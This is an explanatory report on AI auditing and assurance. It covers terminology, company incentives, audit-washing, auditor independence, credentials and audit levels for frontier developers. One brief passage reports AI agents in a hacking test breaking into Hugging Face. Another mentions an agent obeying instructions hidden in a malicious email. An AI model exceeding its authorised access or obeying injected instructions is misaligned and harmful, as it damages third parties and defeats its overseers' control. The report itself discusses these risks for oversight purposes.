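If the firm replaced "audit" with "assurance" in the title and changed nothing else, the bank would have the same evidence and the same conclusion, although practitioners say companies find "assurance" easier to accept. The substance would change if the firm also changed the engagement, such as by checking the vendor's statement instead of testing the controls itself, or by giving limited rather than reasonable assurance.

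The intended readers may change too. A firm can write a report for a regulator, using criteria that suit the regulator's purpose, and restrict who may use the report. The vendor might still show the report to the bank, but the firm would not have considered what the bank needed to know. ISAE 3000 requires the firm to warn readers when it has used criteria designed for a specific purpose.

The bank may also want to know whether it could sue the firm if the report turned out to be wrong. Carrier and Brown say that auditors and assurers are liable to the intended users, and give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the failures of its clients Enron and WorldCom. The IAASB is more cautious, saying that a firm does not necessarily owe a reader a legal duty just because the report does not restrict who may use it. Whether the firm owes such a duty depends on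 the circumstances and local law, so the bank cannot rely on the word "audit" or "assurance" to give it a claim.

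## Why do firms resist the word audit, and does assurance persuade them?

There is little evidence for the usual explanation, which is that companies associate "audit" with fault-finding and penalties, and "assurance" with confidence they can show to customers. Several practitioners dislike the word "audit", but mostly because they find it confusing. If the usual explanation is right, an outside firm could win more clients by renaming its service, but most of the reasons a company might avoid an audit would apply to the same work under another name.

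### What practitioners say about the two words

Kim and colleagues describe audits as "more punitive" because an audit determines what is wrong with a system and which rules it breaks. They say assurance is often more constructive because the assessor keeps working with the people involved to reduce risks. They add that audits focus on outcomes and usually come after launch, while assurance also covers how a team builds the system and can start much earlier.

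These are differences in the work, so they do not show how a company would react to the same work under a new name. Kim and colleagues did not test this by offering anyone the same examination under two names.

Danielle Supkis Cheek, the Caseware accountant, also prefers "assurance", for a different reason. In November 2025 she told the Journal of Accountancy that "assurance over AI" is clearer, because people could take "AI audit" to mean a financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. But her company calls its document an "evaluation report", because "assurance" is often a regulated term and misusing it can create a legal problem for a firm.

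Gaute Brynildsen, who runs internal audit at the Norwegian insurer Gjensidige, dislikes the word "audit" because it makes most people think of financial audits, which he describes as looking backwards. He says in *Auditing AI*, an episode of the mnemonic security podcast, that his team examines every kind of risk and tries to improve the company. He thinks the word undersells this work, but he still uses it. In one audit, his team pushed for a pricing model that staff could explain to customers. In another, it used network logs to find out which departments were using outside AI models, then told managers where staff needed guidance rather than pursuing individuals. Both audits were constructive in Kim and colleagues' sense, although Brynildsen, as an employee, does not have to win clients.

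The most direct evidence against the usual explanation comes from *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. Several with experience in fields such as finance said that "audit" has a specific regulatory meaning and that people should not use it casually. Carrier and Brown make the same objection. Other interviewees found "audit" a useful shorthand for explaining their services to clients, which suggests that the word does not regularly drive clients away.

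All of this testimony comes from people who carry out or study such examinations. A company that turned down an audit might give different reasons.

### What managers say

Houghton and King surveyed British managers, which comes closer to asking the customers. They asked which term the managers preferred for the processes that ensure that AI works and that people use it as intended. The table shows the four most popular answers.

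| Preferred term | All businesses | Small and medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 30% | 24% | 34% |
| AI quality assurance | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| AI risk management | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| AI assurance | 10% | 11% | 9% |

Only one in ten managers preferred "AI assurance", the British government's term. Another one in five chose "AI quality assurance", so the word "assurance" may not be the problem. Houghton and King found that managers were more comfortable with terms they knew from existing business processes, and many companies already have a quality assurance team.

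The survey cannot show whether managers prefer "assurance" to "audit", because "audit" was not one of the options. In a separate question, 94 per cent said they were familiar with compliance audits and 62 per cent with bias audits, but they may be familiar with audits and still dread them.

The claim is only a plausible guess until someone tests it. An assurance firm could do so by offering the same examination at the same price to a random set of companies, using "audit" in half the letters and "assurance" in the other half. If 10 per cent of companies would reply to the first letter and 15 per cent to the second, the firm would need to write to about 1,400 companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It should also record what scope and access each company accepted, because a friendlier name might attract companies that want an easier examination.

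### Objections to the examination itself

Some companies may avoid an audit because they expect to do badly. In Houghton and King's survey, only 44 per cent of managers whose organisations already used AI were comfortable demonstrating compliance with British regulations. Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) thought companies would tend to do the bare minimum the law requires, and said companies often see fines as an acceptable risk.

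A company may also worry that someone will use the findings against it in court. If the résumé tool's vendor kept selling it after an auditor reported an impact ratio of 0.75, a rejected applicant's lawyer could argue that the vendor knew about the problem. ABA Journal's *Beyond the Hype*, written by lawyers who audit AI, stresses legal privilege, which can keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. A company generally loses that protection when it shares an audit report, even if it calls the document an "assurance report", so privilege suits a private check better than a report for customers.

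A favourable report can help a company in court, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so a company would ideally learn the result before anyone wrote it down. *Trust and Transparency in AI* describes something close to this, where the company could talk to the auditor before the auditor completed an official report. Customers benefit if the company uses that time to fix faults but are worse off if it argues for softer wording, and they may have no way to tell which happened.

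A vendor's fear of exposing trade secrets depends on who will see its code, where they will see it and what they may publish. Calling the work "assurance" instead of an "audit" doesn't change these terms. If the vendor gives less access because it expects assurance to be less intrusive, the auditor will be able to verify less.

Cost is a separate obstacle. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), which discusses hiring tools in Japan, notes that companies had little reason to pay for an audit because no law required one. It suggests that some would give up their hiring tools if a full external audit cost more than the tools were worth. It also predicts that auditors would turn down work if they could be liable for discrimination and the fee did not reflect that risk. An audit can also take up staff time and delay a release. Limited assurance is cheaper, but only because the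 firm providing it does less work.

Another problem is that the criteria are unsettled. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, asked in the Journal of Accountancy, "What's the definition against which we're testing things?" The professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* said that someone had to judge how much documentation was enough. A company can reasonably hesitate to pay for a verdict if another auditor might have reached a different one. A different name can be useful in this case, as long as the work changes too. If suitable criteria do not exist, an auditor can offer agreed-upon procedures, with no verdict, and should not call them an audit.

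Finally, a company may fear being the only one examined. If one vendor publishes a ratio of 0.75 and a rival with a ratio of 0.65 publishes nothing, a buyer might choose the rival. Calling the report "assurance" would not solve this problem. The first vendor would be safer if a law or an industry agreement also covered the rival, or if buyers demanded the same report from every vendor.

Calling an audit "assurance" can correct a misunderstanding. A manager who thinks an auditor will inspect the accounts, or is looking for someone to punish, might then agree to a meeting. But the new name won't change the manager's objections about access, price and who will read the report.

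### Why companies pay for assurance

Providers sell assurance mainly as a way to win business. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* offers it to companies preparing to sell AI products to large organisations, whose buyers want to know about the risks of using a supplier. It also suggests using an assurance report to answer questions from boards and regulators. When PwC launched the service, it said the public wants confidence in AI too. These pages show what PwC thinks will appeal to clients, but they are not evidence that its reports bring in sales.

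Other companies make similar promises about audits. IBM's *What is an AI audit?* says audits help build trust among customers and investors. Petronella Tech's *AI Audit* uses the word "audit" as a selling point, saying it signals evidence, criteria and independence. Some companies advertise that they have been audited. The software company MindBridge tells customers in *Beyond the Black Box* that it underwent a "third-party algorithm audit" by Holistic AI.

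Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, uses both words in a press release. It calls Schellman, the firm that examined the agents, an "auditor" and says the resulting certificate gives customers "third-party assurance". This kind of marketing can use both words because the audit is the examination the company went through and assurance is what the customer gets from it.

A customer's demand may persuade firms much more than either word does. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees worked with a multinational consulting firm that asked a supplier to get certified. The process was "very intensive" for the supplier, but afterwards it could also do business with many of the consulting firm's peers. This is a single case, told from the customer's side.

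The supplier's decision depends partly on whether an audit would earn back its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that the résumé tool's vendor is competing for a contract that would earn it £400,000, and a thorough audit costs £60,000. If a good report would raise the vendor's chance of winning from 30 to 50 per cent, it is worth £80,000 on average (0.2 × £400,000), which is £20,000 more than it costs. If the report would raise the chance only to 40 per cent, it is worth £40,000, and the audit isn't worth buying unless the vendor can show the same report to other customers. So the vendor needs to know how much buyers care about the report and how many of them will accept it.

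Insurance could provide another incentive. An insurer such as AIUC, which also certifies AI agents, can lower the premium of a company with a good report or cover a risk that the insurer would otherwise refuse. The Journal of Accountancy reports that AIUC and the AICPA are piloting a joint assurance certification, which they expect to launch fully in early 2027. Desai explains that it combines AIUC's certificate with a SOC 2 examination, an accountant's report on a supplier's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Many corporate buyers already know SOC 2 reports, so the joint certification may increase demand more than a new name would.

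Accountants' bodies in the United States and Canada also see growing demand and consider their profession ideally placed to meet it, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. In Britain, DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. DSIT thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI fell. But third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market, and Groves and colleagues say that demand for third-party work has lagged behind supply. Two of their interviewees thought companies had too little reason to buy assurance without regulation and legal liability. The British government has promoted the word "assurance" for years, but this does not seem to have been enough to attract customers.

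### Audit-washing

The main objection to selling audits as "assurance" is that it invites audit-washing, meaning favourable but empty reports. An auditor that promises clients a report they can show to customers may find it hard to include findings the clients would rather hide.

The vendor's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose another firm offers a narrow examination for £15,000 that covers bias by sex but ignores age and disability. If buyers see only that the vendor has a clean report, the narrow examination raises its chance of winning to 50 per cent, the same as the thorough one. The vendor then gains £65,000 on average, compared with £20,000 from the thorough examination. If buyers read the scope and the narrow report raises the chance only to 32 per cent, the report is worth £8,000, so the vendor loses money on it and does better with the thorough examination.

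Desai warns that many buyers may not be that careful. Even among companies with genuine certificates, the amount of work done to meet the standard can vary widely. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the criteria in ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

Companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. Casper and colleagues point out that they can also disclose only some of the relevant information or decide which auditors get privileged access. Large companies can also help shape the audit criteria. Without clear legal requirements, companies have an incentive to look cooperative without changing much.

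Calling an assessment an "audit" does not prevent any of this. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen warns that people can point to their auditing and red-teaming even though "something is missing". MindBridge calls its audit by Holistic AI "a deep collaboration". The collaboration may be harmless, since an auditor needs help from the company's staff, but a customer should ask whether Holistic AI was free to publish an adverse conclusion.

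The best reply is that, in a voluntary market, auditors can examine only the companies that accept their terms, and even a modest examination may find a fault. A company that has a good experience might also agree to a deeper examination next time. Groves and colleagues recommend that, where regulation is weak, the field explain how assurance helps clients enter markets and earn revenue, while still serving accountability. Their interviewees disagreed about how much to compromise. Some thought even imperfect standards would create momentum, while others feared poor standards would reduce assurance to a symbolic exercise.

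The reply is a good defence of friendly marketing, but it does not justify lenient conclusions. An auditor can explain the commercial benefits, treat staff with respect and give the company time to repair faults, while still refusing to leave age discrimination out of the scope and keeping the right to publish a bad result. A weak report may be better than none if its limits are obvious. If they are not, it could be worse, because without a report, a buyer might have run its own trial.

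### Six companies that agreed to hire an auditor

In September 2026, six of the largest AI and technology companies agreed in a White House accord to work with an "independent external auditor", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary and the companies' lawyers could have asked for a softer word, it is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that companies will not accept anything called an audit.

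The accord is weaker evidence that the companies welcome being examined. All six signed together, so none had to fear being the only one examined, and a refusal would have been conspicuous at a time of public concern about AI. NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously committed to them.

The companies also left most of the details open. Desai says the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes it as calling for "outside auditors or evaluators", so a company that dislikes the word "auditor" may be able to use "evaluator" instead. According to Stan, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. A company may not mind the word "auditor" if it can still negotiate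 what the auditor will examine.

The accord therefore fits the view that companies care more about the terms of an examination than about its name. Their contracts with auditors would be better evidence, if the companies publish them. A company that accepted the word "audit" but feared the examination would probably insist on a narrow scope, limited access and a veto over publication.

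## Why is AI auditing treated as a separate discipline?

The five main reasons to treat AI auditing as a separate discipline are that auditors must be independent, apply agreed criteria, follow rules of evidence, serve readers outside the company, and combine skills in a way that no older profession does. The first four are good reasons to separate auditing from model testing, safety research, consultancy and internal compliance. The fifth is weaker, and practitioners disagree about whether AI auditors need a new profession or should work within the existing accounting profession.

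### Auditing and the work around it

An engineer could run the same test on a chatbot in any of the roles below. The roles differ in the question the engineer has to answer and in who relies on the answer.

| Work | Main question | Who usually relies on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | How does the model behave on these tasks? | The developer, and sometimes the public |
| Safety research | Why do models behave this way, and what would make them safer? | Other researchers |
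| Consultancy | How can this company improve? | The company |
| Internal compliance | Are staff following the law and the company's rules? | Managers and the board |
| Third-party audit | Does the system or company meet the stated criteria? | Customers, regulators and other intended users |

An evaluator who is not independent of the developer may have a reason to pass its system. Suppose a developer's compliance team finds, a week before launch, that its chatbot often gives the wrong dose for a common medicine. The team reports to managers whose bonuses depend on the launch, so it may decide that the problem can wait. The NTIA notes that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. But it also describes internal evaluations as more mature and robust than independent ones, and warns that pressure to open them to outsiders could make companies examine themselves less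 rigorously. Outside audits are therefore more useful as a check on internal compliance than as a replacement for it.

Without agreed criteria, two honest auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. Suppose a chatbot refuses 97 per cent of requests for help with fraud. It passes if the auditor requires 95 per cent and fails if the auditor requires 99, and the company can hire the more lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations testing frontier models disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often do not state the standard for passing. However, a company can tune a model to meet fixed criteria without making it safer, and standards that take years to revise fall behind the technology.

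Rules of evidence separate auditing from safety research less clearly, because good researchers also document their methods, and some register their plans before an experiment. But researchers can pursue the most interesting question. Getting a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon is a discovery even if it took 10,000 attempts on an old version. An auditor has to examine the less interesting parts of the scope as well, and has to find out how often the failure happens in the version on sale. Otherwise readers could mistake a striking example for a typical one.

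One of Brundage and colleagues' proposed measures of audit quality is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Simple agreement can be misleading here. Suppose two auditors each pass 90 of the same 100 systems, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If each had chosen the 90 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

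κ = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At a kappa of 0.11, a company with a doubtful system would have a good chance of getting a different verdict by changing auditors.

Auditing differs from consultancy most obviously because auditors have a duty to outside readers. A consultant who finds a serious fault can tell only the client, who can ignore the report and keep it private. Financial auditors have duties to investors and the public that come before their duties to the client. People who evaluate frontier models mostly work under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that some developers do not even name their outside testers. A buyer who reads that "external experts" tested a model cannot tell whether those experts were satisfied.

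Interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study agreed that assurance work requires technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. An accountant working alone might confirm that a company ran a safety test without noticing that the test was too easy, while an engineer might notice that but accept a manager's word that the company had tested the right model. Desai argues that the field needs both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

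However, no one person needs all of these skills. A lead auditor can bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Aviation certification and environmental auditing also combine engineering with law. The need for varied skills is therefore a better argument for mixed teams than for a new profession.

### A new industry or an old profession?

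In 2022, Koshiyama and colleagues envisaged a new industry for auditing and assuring algorithms. They define algorithm auditing as the research and practice of assessing, mitigating and assuring an algorithm's legality, ethics and safety. Their definition covers the whole development process, including staff training, test data, repairs and "circuit breaker" software. They consider machine learning particularly challenging because systems that can evolve are harder to test than programs that follow fixed steps.

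Brown of BABL AI thinks the field is wasting time on questions that accountants answered long ago, such as how to structure auditors' independence and what makes a report credible. ISAE 3000 already covers much of this, and a related standard governs how firms manage the quality of their work. Brown points out that environmental auditing, cybersecurity assurance and sustainability reporting also had to develop new methods, and did so without abandoning the existing profession.

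Brown's main evidence is the European audits of large online platforms, which use a method based on ISAE 3000. Most of the requirements concerned procedures, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, and the biggest accounting firms could handle those. Judging how the algorithms behaved was harder, because criteria barely existed and each firm had to construct its own from the law. The audits are good evidence that auditors can apply the accountants' rules to algorithms, but weaker evidence that the resulting audits are reliable. Brown's firm had also urged the European Commission to take this approach.

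Brown also identifies gaps beyond the criteria. An AI system can give different answers to the same question, and auditors have no settled guidance on how many answers to sample or how much variation is material. Few practitioners have both assurance training and the technical skill to evaluate a model. The sampling problem concerns the rules of evidence, so adapting assurance to AI requires more than new criteria.

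The two positions overlap a good deal. Koshiyama and colleagues want an algorithm audit to deliver formal assurance, as a financial audit does, and Brown wants new technical criteria and training. A new industry could also follow an old profession's rules. The main disagreement is over how much an auditor should do and promise. For Koshiyama and colleagues, auditing includes repairing the system and ends with assurance that it is legal, ethical and safe. For Brown, an auditor gives an opinion on a specific claim, and "the system is fair" is too vague to audit. Brown's version offers readers less, but it is easier to defend because it avoids the self-review threat and does not ask auditors to vouch for safety before anyone has agreed what "safe" means.

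Accountants also have ways to punish bad auditors, which a new industry would need to create. A professional body can discipline an accountant who signs a careless report. An AI specialist who voluntarily follows the assurance standard ISAE 3000 might lose clients for doing the same, but usually has no licence that can be revoked. However, accountants are paid by the companies they audit, and the profession has never fully solved this conflict of interest.

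### When the company pays

The company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and negotiates the scope. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies selected. This is an overstatement, since government institutes and academics also test models, but it fits most paid work.

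An auditor can feel pressure to report favourably even if its fee does not depend on the result. Suppose a firm earns a fixed £200,000 for an annual audit. If its chance of winning next year's contract is 90 per cent after a favourable report and 40 per cent after an adverse one, the adverse report costs it an expected £100,000 in next year's fees alone (0.5 × £200,000). Evaluators who take no money from developers face a similar problem, because a developer can refuse them access to its next model.

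Financial auditors try not to depend on any one client, and a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. Staying below that threshold would be hard in frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, and charged them equally, would get 16.7 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, though an auditor could also take on other kinds of client.

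### Enron, Wirecard and the Boeing 737 MAX

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor who challenged the accounts therefore risked losing the consulting fees as well as the audit fee, and might also have had to criticise work that Arthur Andersen had helped design.

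The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and stopped those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the same clients. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board. The company still pays its auditor, however, and PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised audit firms for box-ticking and poor attention to detail.

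Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. In 2021 Germany passed the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, which made listed companies change auditors after ten years, tightened the limits on consulting and increased auditors' liability. Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard as an example of how dependence on large clients can distort an auditor's incentives. But they say that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, so greater independence might not have been enough to catch it.

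The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator delegates its work to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees certify parts of the aircraft on its behalf, and they ended up certifying 96 per cent of the parts. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

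Boeing's certifiers were its own employees, so the arrangement was not a third-party audit. It is still a useful warning for AI, because an official title did not protect them from their managers. Brundage and colleagues also conclude that a regulator needs its own technical experts, or it may end up approving whatever the company tells it.

### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

The simplest remedy is to make auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, requires this in its AEF-1 standard. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter goes beyond disclosure and says that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or do other significant business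 with them. It also says that the evaluators should have full editorial control and that their pay should never depend on what they find.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, and it allows evaluators' donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the charity of their father, who has also invested in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but people in this small field do move between developers and evaluators, and a rule that covers only current employment would miss many conflicts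 of interest.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. Brundage and colleagues support this, but they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many other experts hold shares in developers, which they may be unable to sell quickly because the companies are private. The proposed compromise would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. A former employee could then end up doing the real work while the lead auditor is in charge only in name. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would at least make them accountable for the result.

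### Other ways to pay

Even with disclosure and cooling-off periods, the audited company still controls the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, business customers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they pay for failures, but they may take little interest in harms their policies exclude. A central fund would help most if someone other than the company also chose the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would handle accreditation, funding and independence together.

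Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide some experimental evidence for this approach. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

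The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the source of payment. Inspectors can also check a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about an AI company's safety practices. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a particular payment model for frontier AI, but they want progress towards one by the end of 2026.

To protect an auditor who has published unfavorable findings, a law or contract would have to guarantee access to the company's later models as well. Changing who pays for the audit would not guarantee that access.

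### Auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee AI auditors. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To test the quality of an audit, it could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Its board would include people from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove members, so that no single government or industry controlled it.

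Creating such a body could take years because it would need new laws. Until then, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists fund public reviews of auditors' work. These reviews could embarrass a careless auditor but could not stop it from working. AI companies would have to fund the reviews without controlling them, or the reviewers would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

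### What each credential certifies

Groves and colleagues use "certification" to mean recognising that a person is competent and "accreditation" to mean assessing an organisation that provides assurance. But companies also use "certification" for management systems and products, so a buyer should check what a certificate covers.

| Scheme | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for individuals, such as ISACA's AAIA or BABL AI's auditor certificate | A person's knowledge or training | Whether that person does a particular audit well |
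| ISO/IEC 42006 | The firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the companies' AI works |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | How any particular AI system performs |
| SOC 2 examination | A supplier's controls over matters such as security and privacy | Much of how an AI product behaves |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | Risks and uses that the tests did not cover |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A national accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent, which makes it harder for an unqualified firm to sell certificates.

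The AICPA and AIUC jointly offer a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, to cover both the company and the product. A customer with only the SOC 2 report might know that the supplier protects its data but not whether the supplier's AI agent follows instructions hidden in a malicious email. Desai calls the combination promising but says the assessors must still show that they are expert and independent.

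Britain has tried to build up the profession as a whole. According to Brown, DSIT committed £11 million to an AI Assurance Innovation Fund in its September 2025 roadmap. Through the roadmap, it also brought together a group to lay the foundations for a future profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework, though the roadmap does not certify anyone.

In a study published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT in July 2025, Groves and colleagues are cautious about what certificates can achieve. Their interviewees supported certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some thought standards limit what assurance can examine. The study recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, because auditing AI in finance requires different knowledge from auditing social media. It also calls for strong professional norms and an ethical culture, since an auditor can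 pass an exam and still give in to a client. Regulators are also considering who is qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence of evaluators of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

### Choosing what to examine

A qualified, independent auditor can still examine the wrong thing. In September 2026 CDT set out eight factors that it considers necessary for effective third-party assessment. It warned that a poorly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. It cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools as an example, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Better-qualified auditors would not have fixed this, because the law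 determined what they had to check.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives several reasons why good assessment is difficult. Tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, and it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. Stricter rules on payment and qualifications cannot solve these problems. Auditors will need help from safety researchers and model testers, even if auditing remains a separate job.

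## How are the developers of the most advanced AI audited?

Outside examiners of frontier developers usually review a single model, safety report or incident, and only some of these reviews meet the definition of an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because some of the most serious risks come from models and decisions that customers never see.

### Why audit the whole company?

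Suppose an auditor spends a month testing a developer's public chatbot and finds that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. The finding could be correct and still mislead a government that wants to know whether the developer is safe. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. It can happen in four ways:

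- The developer has other models. Staff may be using a more capable one, with fewer safeguards and access to the company's own code.
- The developer changes the chatbot's settings after the test. Loosening a filter or connecting a new tool can make the same model more dangerous.
- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm when other software lets it use tools over many steps.
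- The product is secure but the company is not. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it without the filters that the auditor tested.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why internal models matter to auditors. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of them used a "highly-persistent internal model". An auditor who tested only OpenAI's products would not have examined that model.

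Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study a company's governance and computing hardware as well as its models. Governance matters because one company might let its safety team delay a launch, while another with an identical model and test results might overrule its team. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that a company has not disclosed.

A company-wide audit is slow and expensive, and a customer who only wants to know whether a chatbot leaks data may learn more from a narrow test. Brundage and colleagues accept narrow audits if the auditors explain how the part they examined relates to the whole.

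### What risks should the audit cover?

Brundage and colleagues list four categories as a minimum:

- Intentional misuse: someone uses the system to do harm, such as committing fraud or developing a biological weapon.
- Unintended system behaviour: the system does something harmful that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files.
- Information security: someone steals the model's weights or customers' data, or sabotages the system.
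- Emergent social phenomena: people come to harm through their dealings with the system, for example by becoming emotionally dependent on it.

To check the list, they went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The categories covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. This check is useful, but it cannot show whether the list covers kinds of harm that have never happened. The list also leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

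Auditors may struggle most to find criteria for emergent social phenomena. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' policies only partially cover these phenomena, and that California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not cover them at all.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor has checked and how much they have taken on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues made the rough cost estimates below, along with forecasts of when each level would become possible.

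| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and some confidential information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, extensive records and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
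| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous hacking ability before anyone uses it, inside or outside the company.

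At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own hacking tests on one system, reads the company's documents about that system and interviews a few key staff. This can rule out glaring problems, such as a dangerous ability that standard tests would reveal. But the auditor takes the company's word that it tested its other models, and cannot rule out abilities that only a very skilled tester could uncover. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such limited work an audit.

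At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the developer's hacking tests, compares release records with what staff say, and confirms that the model it tested is the one in use. The auditor can detect carelessness and selective reporting in the areas it samples, but assumes that those areas are typical and that nobody is deliberately deceiving it. If the developer had skipped the test for one of 40 internal models, an auditor that checked ten at random would have a 75 per cent chance of missing it.

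At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years and follows major training runs and releases as they happen. It can compare the computing power the developer used with the training runs the developer disclosed, so a large secret run should show up as unexplained computing use. The auditor still has to trust that its monitoring equipment works, and users have to trust that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Someone other than the developer must fund the audit.

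At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company has ample resources and is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice, check computer chips for tampering and attack their own monitoring systems to find weaknesses. They could detect even fairly small hidden training runs, though not a completely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues have this level in mind for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

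They regarded AAL-1 as the highest level then reached in practice. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

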